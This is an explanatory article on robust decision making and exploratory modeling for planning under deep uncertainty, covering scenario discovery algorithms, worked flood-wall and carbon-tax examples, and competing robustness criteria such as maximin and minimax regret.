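# Robust decision making and exploratory modeling: testing plans against many possible futures

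## Planning when forecasts cannot be trusted

Robust decision making is a family of methods for judging plans when no forecast of future conditions is very reliable. Analysts simulate a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails, rather than picking the plan that does best under one forecast. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit policy institute in California, developed most of these methods from the 1990s onward. Water agencies adopted them early because a reservoir or sea wall has to work for decades under conditions that nobody can know in advance.

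The methods grew out of a dispute about combat models. In the early 1980s RAND was putting much effort into computer simulations of military campaigns to inform decisions about weapons and strategy, but some of its own staff distrusted the results. In April 1982 Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands (the Malvinas), and a few days later a British task force set sail. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the voyage left ample time for analysis, so the skeptics challenged the modelers to predict how the fighting would go. The modelers declined, saying their simulations were meant to give "insight", not predictions. The skeptics wondered how useful insight could be if it came from a model whose predictions nobody would defend.

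The skeptics' question was fair, but it was arguably the wrong test for a model. British planners in April 1982 had to decide which forces to bring and how to use them, and even a perfectly accurate probability of victory would not have settled those choices. A cruder model might still have shown which choices would go badly if, say, Argentine anti-ship missiles worked better than expected, as they did.

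### What an untestable model is good for

Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, developed this reply into a general account of how to use computers in policy work. The paper, a RAND note written for the US Army, begins with a satire in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff commission the best combat simulation money can buy. Experts include every factor that might decide a battle, and the program grows to several million lines. Setting up its hundreds of thousands of inputs takes so long that analysts can run only a few cases, and someone occasionally finds that a tiny change in one input has a large effect on the outcome. The project eventually becomes too unwieldy to continue, and work begins at once on a successor.

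Such models are hard to trust because they cannot be checked against experiments. Bankes argued that neither their size nor primitive programming tools were to blame, since digital wind tunnels and the codes that simulate nuclear explosions are also enormous, were often written in old languages such as Fortran, and have been great successes. Engineers can test those programs experimentally, but nobody can test a model of a third world war that way. Similar trouble arises wherever the historical record is thin, theory is immature, the starting conditions are guesses, or small errors in the inputs grow into large errors in the results. Checking parts of a model against data helps, but usually leaves too much uncertainty for detailed prediction.

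A year later, in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Bankes defined the distinction in the form that later work has kept. A consolidative model combines what people know about a system and, once validated, can stand in for that system. An exploratory model shows what follows from many different sets of assumptions, without favoring any one set. The distinction depends more on how people use a model than on how they write it, so the same program could serve either purpose.

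This also gives the modelers' word "insight" a definite meaning. Each run of an exploratory model shows what follows if a set of assumptions holds. People are poor at working out such consequences unaided when a system is nonlinear (when effects are out of proportion to their causes), and even small models can surprise their builders. One plausible run can be enough to refute a confident claim that something could never happen. Bankes compared the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through an argument but doesn't make the argument stronger. The analysis produces a chain of reasoning that others can inspect, but people must establish outside the model whether a given run bears on the real decision.

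Analysts cannot run every plausible model with every plausible input because there are too many combinations. Testing only the highest and lowest value of each input is not safe either, since a nonlinear model may produce unexpected results at values in between. Analysts therefore have to choose which cases to run. Bankes accepted that this choice would rest on human judgment and that the resulting picture would be imperfect but would improve with more runs.

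### Deep uncertainty

Such a model is called for when uncertainty is "deep." *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines uncertainty as deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its key inputs, or the value of the possible outcomes. A narrower definition, also common, covers only the model and the probabilities and treats conflicts over values separately.

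In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can reliably quantify, from uncertainty, which they cannot. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank working paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), illustrates the distinction with car crashes. An insurer does not know which drivers will crash this year, but has enough records to calculate how likely a crash is. No such records exist for how a region will use its land two generations from now.

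Deep uncertainty is more than a shortage of data. A town can drill to find out how firm its soil is, but climate change has no past equivalent to show how often each outcome occurs. Climate models also share some flaws, so the spread between their results does not measure how wrong they might all be. Kalra and colleagues warn that further research may even increase the uncertainty as it takes up new questions. People with the same data can also disagree, for instance over how much weight to give losses that will fall on their grandchildren.

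People are also too confident in their forecasts. In the US Federal Reserve's survey of professional forecasters, economists give a range that should contain the next year's change in GDP nine times out of ten. From 1993 to 2010, the true figure fell outside the range in six of the 18 years. With well-judged ranges, that would have happened about twice. Over longer periods, the structure of the system itself can change. In the 1970s, analysts projected American energy use to 2000 from a century of data in which energy use had risen in step with national output. Nearly all the projections were far too high, because the oil shock of 1973 set off changes in technology, policy and behavior that ended that relationship.

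### Predict, then act

The traditional way to analyze a decision is to agree first on what the future holds, as a single estimate or as a set of probabilities, and then to calculate which option does best. Its critics call this "predict-then-act", or "agree-on-assumptions". It works well when the assumptions are solid. Kalra and colleagues show what happens when they are not, using the question of whether to protect New Orleans against category 5 hurricanes, the strongest class. Engineers put the cost of building and running the defenses at about $20 billion. The benefit is the flood damage avoided, added up over the life of the system:

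B = Σ pₙ · dₙ / (1 + δ)ⁿ

Here pₙ is the probability that such a hurricane strikes in year n, dₙ is the damage if it does, and δ is the discount rate, which sets how much less later losses count. US regulations require analysts to calculate the sum twice, using discount rates of 3 and 7 percent.

| Assumptions | Benefit at 7 percent | Benefit at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| A 1-in-500-year event, with direct losses of about $25 billion | $1.3 billion | $6 billion |
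| The same, but the probability rises fivefold over the century | $2.4 billion | $23 billion |
| The probability rises, and the full cost of a flood is $60 billion | $4.8 billion | $46 billion |

The defenses would cost $20 billion, which is more than their benefit in four of these cells and less in two. All the inputs are defensible. In the lower two rows, the official procedure gives opposite answers at its two prescribed discount rates. New defenses may also attract jobs or draw people into areas at risk. Allowing for these side effects could double or halve the benefit, which would widen its range to between $0.6 billion and $92 billion.

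An analyst can still calculate a single number by assigning subjective probabilities, say one chance in three that hurricanes stay as they are and two in three that they become more frequent. But that number depends on probabilities that nobody can derive from evidence.

Planning around a single forecast also makes political debate worse. Parties who understand that the assumptions determine the answer will push for assumptions that favor the option they already wanted, and opponents of a plan can attack its forecast without discussing its merits. Whichever side wins, the plan may be brittle, meaning that it is best under the agreed forecast but poor or disastrous under others. Kalra and colleagues compare a crop that yields steadily in drought and heavy rain with one that yields more in a year of normal rainfall but otherwise fails. The second crop can be a sensible choice for a farmer with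 insurance or savings to cover the bad years, but it is reckless for a farmer whom two failed harvests would ruin.

### Starting from the plan

The alternative, "agree-on-decisions", starts with a proposed plan rather than a forecast. Analysts test the plan under a wide range of assumptions, including those of every party to the dispute, to find out where it fails. Both approaches can use the same measure of success, such as cost per vaccination for a health ministry choosing between mobile and central clinics. Under predict-then-act, the ministry would first predict where people will live and what travel will cost them, then calculate which option is cheaper. Under agree-on-decisions, it would compare the clinics under many combinations of settlement patterns and travel costs to see which is cheaper in more of them.

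For example, a city might plan to protect itself with dikes. Model runs might show that the plan leaves people at high risk only if the sea rises more than expected and many more people than forecast also come to live behind the dikes. The city can then ask whether that combination is likely enough to justify higher dikes or rules that steer new housing elsewhere.

This approach still requires judgments of likelihood, but fewer of them and later in the process. Anyone who calls the combination "likely enough to worry about" is using a rough probability. But the city can start work without first agreeing on a probability distribution for sea level, population and everything else. People who expect very different futures may also favor the same change to the plan, each for their own reasons.

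### A town and its flood wall

A hypothetical coastal town has to choose a flood wall. Lempert and colleagues sort the elements of such a problem into four categories, abbreviated XLRM.

X stands for exogenous uncertainties, which are factors that affect the result but that the town cannot control, such as how far the sea will rise by 2080, how often severe storms will come, and how fast the population will grow. Which factors belong in X depends on who is deciding. National insurance rules, for example, are part of X for the town but a choice for the ministry that writes them.

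L stands for policy levers, the actions the town can take. It can build the wall two or three meters high, lay foundations broad enough to carry a higher wall later, or forbid building on low ground. A plan is a set of such actions, possibly with rules for changing them over time.

M stands for measures of success, such as construction cost and the number of homes flooded. The council may turn a measure into a performance goal by setting a threshold the plan has to meet, such as at most 100 flooded homes in any decade.

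R stands for the relationships among the other elements. For example, a storm's strength determines how high the water rises, water that tops the wall floods certain streets, and a wall that looks safe encourages people to build houses behind it. A computer model, called the simulator, usually represents these relationships. It calculates the outcomes of a plan under a set of assumptions.

A future is one complete set of assumptions about everything the town does not control, for example, that the sea is 60 centimeters higher, severe storms are twice as frequent, and the population is up by a third. The whole set of futures is called the ensemble, and the simulator runs the plan once in each future. Five possible values for each of the three uncertainties give 125 futures. A future can also include assumptions about how the system works, so if engineers disagree about how walls fail, the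 town can include two competing explanations, which doubles the ensemble to 250. Testing three candidate plans then takes 750 runs. Lempert and colleagues recommend ensembles of hundreds to millions of cases.

Suppose the two-meter wall misses its goal in 50 of the 250 futures. The analysts chose the values to cover what could happen, without regard to how likely each one is, so this does not mean the wall has a 20 percent chance of failure. Adding a sixth, higher sea level would change the percentage even though the actual risk to the coast stayed the same. It is more useful to look at what the 50 failures have in common. If nearly all of them combine a sea-level rise above 80 centimeters with rapid growth, the council learns that the wall fails mainly when those two conditions occur together. A plan with acceptable results over a wide range of futures is called robust, but measuring robustness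 requires choosing a criterion, and different criteria do not always give the same result.

### Where the ideas came from

Most of the ideas in robust decision making are older than the method. Its practice of stating goals openly and comparing the consequences of each option in each possible state of the world comes from decision analysis, the discipline that designs formal aids to choice. It leaves out decision analysis's single probability distribution over those states and its search for one optimal option. Both suited the 1950s and 1960s, when computing was so scarce that analysts could hope for little more than one best answer to one best estimate.

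Scenario planners, who describe a few contrasting futures without ranking their likelihood, had found that people join a discussion more willingly when they recognize their own expectations in one of the futures, and may then consider the others. But a few hand-picked futures can easily miss the combination of conditions that would make a plan fail, and a large ensemble is less likely to miss it. Robust decision making takes its practice of trying to make plans fail from engineers and bank regulators, who load a system until it breaks, and from military "red teams", which try to defeat their own side's plans. A closely related method is assumption-based planning, which RAND devised to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners using it search a written plan for the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they proved wrong.

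The wider field is now called decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) and has its own scholarly society. It includes methods for planning when to switch from one course of action to another, and info-gap theory, which is used to assess how wrong a best estimate can be before a plan fails. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, presents robust decision making as one important method in this field and describes its goal as managing uncertainty through the choice of action instead of waiting for science to remove it.

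The approach is worth the effort when uncertainty is deep, the planner has many options, and the system is too complicated to follow without a computer. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis will work as well for a town whose only choice is whether to build a standard flood wall, on a river with a long and steady flood record. Even where the conditions hold, the cost of building a suitable simulator has often kept planners from using the method.

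## How a robust decision making analysis works, step by step

A robust decision making analysis is a cycle of five steps. The parties to the decision frame the problem, a computer simulates a plan in every future in the ensemble, analysts look for what the failures have in common, the parties compare the tradeoffs between plans, and someone revises the plan so that it can be tested again. The parties may return to the first step at any point if a result shows that they framed the problem badly.

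### Framing the decision

The parties start by filling in the four XLRM categories: uncertainties, levers, relationships and measures of success. This step needs little computing, but they make many of their most consequential judgments here. In the coastal town, the council decides that more than 100 flooded homes in a decade counts as failure. Engineers supply a range for sea-level rise by 2080, say 0 to 100 centimeters, and planners supply one for population growth, say 0 to 50 percent. The ranges should be wide enough to include what each party expects.

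A performance goal can be absolute, like the limit on flooded homes, or relative, like costing no more than 10 percent above the cheapest plan. Relative goals help when some futures are so harsh that every plan does badly. Under an absolute goal, those futures would count against a plan even though no other plan could have done better.

The parties also need at least one plan to test, such as an agency's existing plan, a proposal from the public debate, or the best plan under a single forecast. The plan does not have to be good, because the later steps are meant to find its faults.

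### Simulating the plan in every future

The simulator produces a large table with each run's assumptions and results in one row. People have to decide how many futures to use and how to pick them.

A grid like the one in the town's first test, with five values for each of three inputs, soon becomes unmanageable. Ten inputs with five values each would give almost ten million futures. Analysts therefore usually take a sample, often by a method called Latin hypercube sampling. A teaching notebook from the Predictive Science Lab introduces it through the Latin square, a grid with exactly one sample in each row and each column. A Latin hypercube applies the same rule to any number of inputs. To choose five futures for the town from two inputs, an analyst cuts each range into five equal bands, draws one value from each band, and pairs the values at random:

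| Future | Sea-level rise (cm) | Population growth (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 33 |
| 2 | 27 | 8 |
| 3 | 51 | 46 |
| 4 | 64 | 24 |
| 5 | 93 | 12 |

Each band of each input appears in exactly one run, so five runs cover both ranges, while a full grid would need 25. To generate 1,000 futures, the analyst divides each input's range into 1,000 bands, regardless of how many inputs there are.

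The method can leave out some combinations of values. None of the five futures above has both a rise of more than 70 centimeters and growth of more than 20 percent, so if the wall fails only under those conditions, this test will miss it. A sample of 1,000 would include about 180 such futures. But the region where a plan fails shrinks quickly when failure depends on more inputs. If a plan fails only when five inputs are all in the top fifth of their ranges, that region is 0.03 percent of the space, and a sample of 1,000 will probably include no futures from it.

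Analysts can also search for failures directly. *Exploratory modeling for analyzing coupled human-natural systems under uncertainty* (Moallemi, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "open exploration", which spreads runs across the whole space, from "directed search", which uses an optimization algorithm to look for particular results, such as a plan's worst possible outcome. A search may find a small region of failure that a sample missed, but it gives a poorer picture of the rest of the space. An analysis can combine both approaches.

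The share of failures in such a sample is not a probability, and neither was the share in the town's grid. The same technique does produce probabilities in ordinary risk analysis, where the analyst has a probability distribution for each input and cuts its range into bands of equal probability. Each run then represents an equal share of the likelihood, so 200 failures in 1,000 runs would give an estimated 20 percent chance of failure. Under deep uncertainty, there is no agreed distribution and the bands are equal only in width, so the share of failures depends on how wide a range people chose for each input. Anyone who does have a distribution can apply it later by weighting the futures, without running the simulator again.

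### Finding where the plan fails

Suppose the town tests its two-meter wall in 1,000 futures and the wall misses the goal in 200 of them. The analysts label each row of the table as a success or a failure, then look for simple conditions that separate the two. This search is called scenario discovery. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) traces the technique to RAND in the early 2000s, where researchers developed it as an alternative to writing scenarios by hand. Analysts using it start with the consequences and work back to the conditions that produced them, whereas a traditional scenario writer imagines a future and then works out its consequences.

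The most common algorithm for this is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It looks for a "box", meaning a set of upper or lower limits on some of the inputs. The first box contains all 1,000 futures, 20 percent of which are failures. For each input, the program tries cutting off a thin slice at either end, for example the tenth of the futures with the least sea-level rise. According to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a software package for exploratory modeling, the program then compares all the trial boxes, keeps the one that most increases the share of failures, and repeats the process from that box.

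In the town's case, the 100 futures with the least sea-level rise might include only two failures. Removing those futures would leave 198 failures among 900 futures, or 22 percent. If the 100 futures with the slowest population growth include eight failures, removing them instead would leave 192, or about 21 percent, so the program removes the futures with the least sea-level rise. The next cut removes a tenth of the remaining 900. The program chooses each cut without considering later ones, and it takes thin slices so that a poor cut does little harm, which is why the method is called "patient." When the peeling ends, the program tests whether adding thin slices back would improve the box, a stage called "pasting."

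Suppose that after about 16 cuts the box contains 180 futures, all with a sea-level rise above 70 centimeters and population growth above 20 percent, and that 150 of these are failures. Two ratios measure how good the box is:

coverage = failures in the box / all failures = 150 / 200 = 75 percent

density = failures in the box / all futures in the box = 150 / 180 = 83 percent

Coverage measures the share of the wall's failures that the box explains. The wall also fails in 50 of the 820 futures outside the box, or 6 percent, and those failures have some other cause. Density measures how consistently the wall fails under the box's conditions. In 30 of the futures inside the box, the wall still meets its goal.

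Coverage and density are called recall and precision, respectively, in machine learning. *REDS* (2019), a paper on scenario discovery algorithms, targets these two ratios instead of overall accuracy. The town's case shows why, since a rule predicting that the wall never fails would be right in 800 of 1,000 futures but useless to the council.

A box should also be simple enough for people to discuss, but simplifying it can lower its density. If the analysts drop the condition on population growth, the box expands to about 300 futures, perhaps 160 of them failures. Coverage rises to 80 percent, but density falls to 53 percent, so the simpler statement, that the wall fails if the sea rises more than 70 centimeters, is wrong almost as often as it is right. It also leaves out the role of population growth, which the town could offset by restricting building on low ground.

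*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench software, shows the same tradeoff in real data. It reuses 882 runs that Bryant and Lempert published in 2010, from a study of a proposal to get a quarter of US energy from renewable sources by 2025. The 89 runs in which the policy was most expensive count as failures.

| Conditions in the box | Runs in the box | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
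|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45 | 45 | 51 percent | 100 percent |
| 4 | 87 | 67 | 75 percent | 77 percent |
| 3 | 95 | 68 | 76 percent | 72 percent |

The algorithm produces a series of boxes, and people have to choose among them. With six conditions, every run in the box is a failure, but the box misses almost half of all failures. A box with three conditions captures three quarters of all failures: a small supply of biomass, a high price for backup supplies, and demand that responds only weakly to price. A fourth condition, a high cost of making fuel from plant fiber, is borderline. It was not statistically significant, but it reappeared in nine of ten repeat analyses on resampled data. Dropping it added one failure and seven successes to the box.

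The main alternative to PRIM is the Classification and Regression Tree (CART), which repeatedly splits the data in two. On the same 882 runs it produced eight boxes, five of which contained failures, and the best had 61 percent coverage and 64 percent density. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that CART often scores better than PRIM on both ratios, but only by using too many boxes to follow. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use no more than three or four scenarios, each built around two or three uncertainties.

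Both algorithms do poorly when conditions trade off against each other. If a smaller rise in sea level is enough to cause failure when storms are stronger, the boundary between success and failure is diagonal, and a box with sides parallel to the axes fits it badly. Some newer algorithms can draw slanted boundaries, but when ter Horst and colleagues tested one against PRIM and CART on eight artificial shapes whose true boundaries they knew, it did not outperform the older methods. Slanted boundaries are also hard to explain. A town council would struggle to debate a scenario like ter Horst and colleagues' example, in which 0.6 times GDP growth, minus 0.4 times the fuel price, plus 1.2 times investment risk, is at most 2.5.

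### Comparing tradeoffs

The parties now have a short description of the conditions in which the plan fails, and they can compare the plan with others under those conditions. Suppose a three-meter wall would cost $30 million more than the two-meter wall. It would prevent an average of $100 million more in flood damage if the conditions in the box came about, but no more otherwise. The extra height is worth its cost, on average, if those conditions have more than a 30 percent chance of occurring. The council still has no agreed probability, but it only has to judge whether the probability is above 30 percent, so a member who puts it at 40 percent and another who puts it at 80 can vote the same way.

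*Modeling Uncertainty in IAV* (Lempert 2016), a talk on climate impact modeling, includes a chart of this kind from a study of the Colorado River. Each axis gives the probability of one scenario, and the areas of the chart show which approach does best under each pair of probabilities. When a comparison is harder to reduce to money, analysts may plot cost against reliability for several plans, once for each scenario, and let the parties decide how much reliability to pay for. At this step, the computer calculates and displays the options but does not have to choose among them.

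### Revising the plan and repeating

The conditions in the box usually suggest what to change. The town could build higher, restrict development, or choose a plan that adapts. Under an adaptive plan, it would build a two-meter wall on broad foundations now, measure sea level regularly, and add another meter once the sea has risen by a set amount. Experts may devise the revision themselves or use an optimization algorithm to suggest one. The analysts then run the new plan through the ensemble and repeat scenario discovery, because fixing one weakness can expose another.

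The cycle ends when the parties can accept the remaining weaknesses or do not want to pay to remove them. Researchers have not established when groups that initially frame the same problem differently will arrive at the same plan. The parties gain a plan that depends less on any single forecast. Lempert describes a public meeting where someone asked the planning director of Southern California's main water wholesaler whether he trusted the climate models his staff used. The director replied that he had confidence in the agency's contingency plans, but not necessarily in the models.

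### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

Robalino and Lempert published an early example of the whole cycle in 2000. Economists generally regard an economy-wide carbon price as the ideal way to cut emissions, but many governments also subsidize low-carbon technology, and people disagree about whether they should. Standard economic models could not settle the question because they largely left out the conditions that would make a subsidy useful, such as buyers who wait until a new technology has worked for someone else.

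The simulator represented energy users as "agents", which chose among technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The agents learned from their own experience and from one another, and the cost of a technology could fall as more of them adopted it. The model had 30 uncertain inputs. Robalino and Lempert accepted only settings that reproduced the economic and energy history of 1950 to 2000 and did not let new technologies spread faster than any had in the past. Within these limits, a genetic algorithm, which generates new candidates from the best earlier ones, searched for futures as different from one another as possible. It produced an ensemble of 1,611 futures. Although all of them matched the historical record, their emissions in the middle of the 21st century differed by up to a factor of ten.

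They tested four plans: no action, a carbon tax, a technology subsidy, and both together. The tax and the subsidy followed rules that responded to events. The tax rose at a fixed yearly rate, though no faster than the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, and it returned to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended permanently once the technology reached a set market share, or if the technology was still below a minimum share after a set number of years. For every plan in every future, they calculated the present value of world economic output and the plan's regret, which is how far it fell short of the best plan in that future.

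The tax alone and the combination consistently beat the other two plans, so the rest of the analysis compared only the tax and the combination. Robalino and Lempert, working before scenario discovery algorithms existed, used a statistical screen to find the five inputs most closely correlated with emissions. One was the damage from climate change. The other four were how fast costs fall as a technology spreads, how quickly users learn from each other, how much they dislike risk, and how they weigh price against performance. These four affect whether a useful technology could fail to spread because everyone is waiting for others to adopt it first.

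The combination had lower regret, and its regret varied less, except in futures where climate damage or the risk of such a standstill was low. The tax alone did slightly better in those futures but could do much worse in the others. The choice therefore depended on how likely people thought serious climate damage and slow adoption were, and the combination was better even if they thought either was only modestly likely.

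This conclusion was based on a close look at only a few of the 30 inputs, so as a final check, a genetic algorithm searched the remaining inputs for futures that would contradict it. The search ran for most of the time it took to write up the study and found none. The analysis did not cover whether later legislatures would keep to the tax and subsidy rules.

### Searching for plans by computer

Four plans are few enough to write by hand, but a group of reservoirs with many operating rules may have millions of possible plans. *Many objective robust decision making for complex environmental systems undergoing change* (Kasprzyk, Nataraj and colleagues, 2013) proposes using an algorithm to find the candidates. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random plans, simulates them, discards the poorer ones, and creates new plans by combining and slightly altering the survivors. It repeats this many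 thousands of times.

When plans are judged on several measures, there is usually no single best plan. One plan "dominates" another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose plan A costs $40 million and leaves 60 homes flooded, plan B costs $55 million and leaves 20, and plan C costs $60 million and leaves 30. The algorithm drops plan C because plan B dominates it. It keeps A and B because choosing between them requires deciding how much to spend to protect a home from flooding. The search ends when it has a set of plans that don't dominate one another, and analysts then test the whole set in a large ensemble of possible futures.

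In the original version, the algorithm searches under one reference future, so it may return plans that do well only there. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared this version with two others. One repeats the search in several difficult futures, and the other scores every candidate across a set of futures during the search itself. Their test case was an imaginary town that discharges pollution into a shallow lake:

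Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + aₜ + Yₜ + Xₜ^q / (1 + Xₜ^q) − b·Xₜ

X is the pollution in the lake, a is the amount the town adds each year, Y is the natural inflow, and b is the share that leaves the lake each year. The fraction represents pollution that returns from the sediment. It rises steeply once X passes a threshold, after which the lake cannot recover on its own. The town wants a low peak of pollution, high economic benefit, a high chance of staying below the threshold, and few abrupt changes in its discharges. The five deeply uncertain quantities are b, q, the average and spread of the natural inflow, and the discount rate.

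Bartholomew and Kwakkel tested all the plans in the same 10,000 futures, which they chose by Latin hypercube sampling. For each measure, they counted the share of futures in which a plan reached a set threshold. They then pooled the plans from the three methods and removed any plan that another dominated on these shares. The table shows how many plans remained.

| How the algorithm searched | Fixed schedule of discharges | Rule applied every ten years | Rule applied every year |
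|---|---|---|---|
| In one reference future | 1 of 90 | 2 of 48 | 6 of 110 |
| In five futures, one at a time | 25 of 291 | 26 of 113 | 58 of 209 |
| Across 50 futures at once | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 22 of 22 |

Nearly all the plans from the single-future search were eliminated when tested across many futures. Searching across 50 futures produced far fewer plans, but none were eliminated. However, those plans generally did worse in the individual reference futures, and a search can tune its plans to the particular futures it uses. Bartholomew and Kwakkel considered the middle method a practical compromise because it sacrificed less performance in individual futures, still took robustness into account, and needed a reasonable amount of computing.

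### Exploring choices together with uncertainties

An evolutionary search finds plans that do well but may show little about why they do well or which of their many choices matter. Kozlova, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Multichoice Modeling*, argue that analysts have become good at exploring uncertainty but still narrow the options too early. In their method, each run draws a random permitted combination of choices as well as a random future, and the analysts then compare the spread of outcomes for different combinations.

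Kozlova and colleagues' simplest case is a Finnish mortgage of €250,000 over 25 years. The bank offered fixed monthly payments and an interest rate that followed a 12-month market rate. An ordinary risk analysis would show how much this offer might cost. Kozlova and colleagues also varied three terms of the contract and simulated all eight combinations in normal times and in an interest-rate crisis. Fixed payments with a three-month rate were cheapest in normal times but among the most expensive options in a crisis. A fixed repayment date with a three-month rate did well in both, but the bank had not presented it as an option.

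The second case was a Finnish company that 3D-prints concrete parts. In a standard analysis, the price of concrete had the most influence on cost, but the company could not simply choose a lower price, because cheaper concrete required a new mixer and the cheapest kind also required a new pump. The choice of concrete accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in cost across the possible upgrades, but 92 percent among combinations that already included the pump and mixer, so the company could see which upgrades to make first. This case varied only the choices and left uncertainty for later. In a third, invented case about a company takeover, the recommended strategy was the one the analysis started with, but the analysis also showed why the alternatives were worse.

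The number of runs required limits the size of problem this approach can handle. Kozlova and colleagues recommend multiplying the number of permitted combinations of choices by one more than the number of uncertain inputs, then by 100. By this rule, the mortgage analysis needed 1,600 runs, but a problem with twenty independent yes-or-no choices and ten uncertain inputs would need more than a billion. For problems of that size, analysts have to screen for the most influential choices first, which can discard choices that matter. In the concrete company's case, a screen based on average influence would have discarded the choice of concrete.

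## What "robust" means, and why the definitions disagree

Analysts score "acceptable results over a wide range of futures" in several ways, which can rank the same plans differently. Suppose the coastal town has three plans for its waterfront. Plan A is a low wall, plan B is a higher wall, and plan C moves the whole district to higher ground. The table shows the district's value after costs, in millions of dollars, in four futures with progressively higher seas.

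| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 65 | 30 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Each plan is the best one in at least one future, so the choice depends on how the town combines four numbers into one.

### The main criteria, applied to one table

In the formulas below, f(x, s) is the result of plan x in future s, and n is the number of futures.

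The maximin criterion, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1950, judges a plan by its worst result:

W(x) = minₛ f(x, s)

Only each plan's worst result matters. These are 0 for A, 30 for B and 45 for C, so C wins. C would still win if A were worth a billion dollars in each of the first three futures.

Leonard Savage's minimax regret criterion (1951) compares each plan with the best available plan y in the same future:

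r(x, s) = maxᵧ f(y, s) − f(x, s)

The winner is the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The best results in the four futures are 100, 90, 65 and 45, which gives these regrets:

| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 55 |

B wins. It is the best plan in only one future, but it is never more than 30 behind.

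Laplace's criterion, also called the principle of insufficient reason, treats all the futures as equally likely and takes the average:

L(x) = (1/n) · Σₛ f(x, s)

A averages 250/4 = 62.5, B averages 235/4 = 58.75 and C averages 45, so A wins.

Leonid Hurwicz's criterion puts a weight α, between 0 and 1, on a plan's best result and the remaining weight on its worst:

H(x) = α · maxₛ f(x, s) + (1 − α) · minₛ f(x, s)

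A scores 100α, B scores 30 + 40α, and C scores 45. C wins if α is below 0.375, B wins between 0.375 and 0.5, and A wins above 0.5. The software package rapid.robustness sets α to 0.5 by default, where A and B tie at 50.

Satisficing, a word the economist Herbert Simon introduced for settling on an option that is good enough, starts from a performance goal t. The score is the share of futures in which the plan meets it:

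S(x) = (number of futures in which f(x, s) ≥ t) / n

| Performance goal | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | A |
| 65 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | B |
| 40 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | C |

Whoever sets the goal can therefore make any of the three plans win.

Engineers often call this share "Starr's domain criterion", but Martin Starr's original proposal from the 1960s measured how often a plan is best rather than how often it is good enough, as Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out in *Tough enough?*. Starr considered every possible way of assigning probabilities to the futures and asked under what share of those assignments each plan has the highest expected value. In the town's case, A is best under about 65 percent of the assignments, B under 29 percent and C under 6 percent.

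More analysis will not show which criterion is correct. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024), a paper on setting prices, notes that maximin and minimax regret rest on natural but incompatible sets of axioms. It suggests checking how well one criterion's choice scores under another. B, the minimax regret choice, guarantees 30, compared with 45 for C. C, the maximin choice, has the largest regret of the three.

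### How often the criteria disagree on real problems

The town's numbers were chosen to produce disagreement. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) examined how common disagreement is in practice by applying ten criteria to three water problems. These were the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia (72 plans, 125 futures), the operation of Lake Como in Italy (19 plans, 28 futures), and flood protection on the Waas, an imaginary river based on a stretch of the Rhine delta (11 plans, 3,000 futures). For each two criteria compared, the table gives the percentage of pairs of plans that both ranked the same way. Maximax, the opposite of maximin, judges a plan by its best result.

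| Criteria compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret and Laplace | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Maximin and Laplace | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Maximin and maximax | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |

Agreement was usually high. If one plan beats another in every future, none of the four criteria will rank it lower. The figures for maximin in Adelaide were low because many plans had a reliability of zero in their worst future and so tied under maximin. A tie under one criterion counts as a disagreement if the other criterion separates the plans, so the low figures partly reflect ties rather than opposite rankings.

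Two criteria that agree on how to order 95 percent of the pairs of plans can still disagree about which plan is best. Adelaide's 72 plans form 2,556 pairs, so the criteria would differ on about 128 of them. The comparison also left out the satisficing share, which robust decision making studies often report.

The Lake Como plans came from a 2016 study by Giuliani and Castelletti, who compared maximin, maximax, Hurwicz, minimax regret and Laplace. According to McPhail and colleagues, the study found that analysts can underestimate a system's performance if they choose a criterion that does not match the decision maker's attitude to risk. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt, in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared five criteria on a policy for Europe's energy transition. They recommend using several criteria, and found it especially informative to report a policy's average result separately from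 the spread around it.

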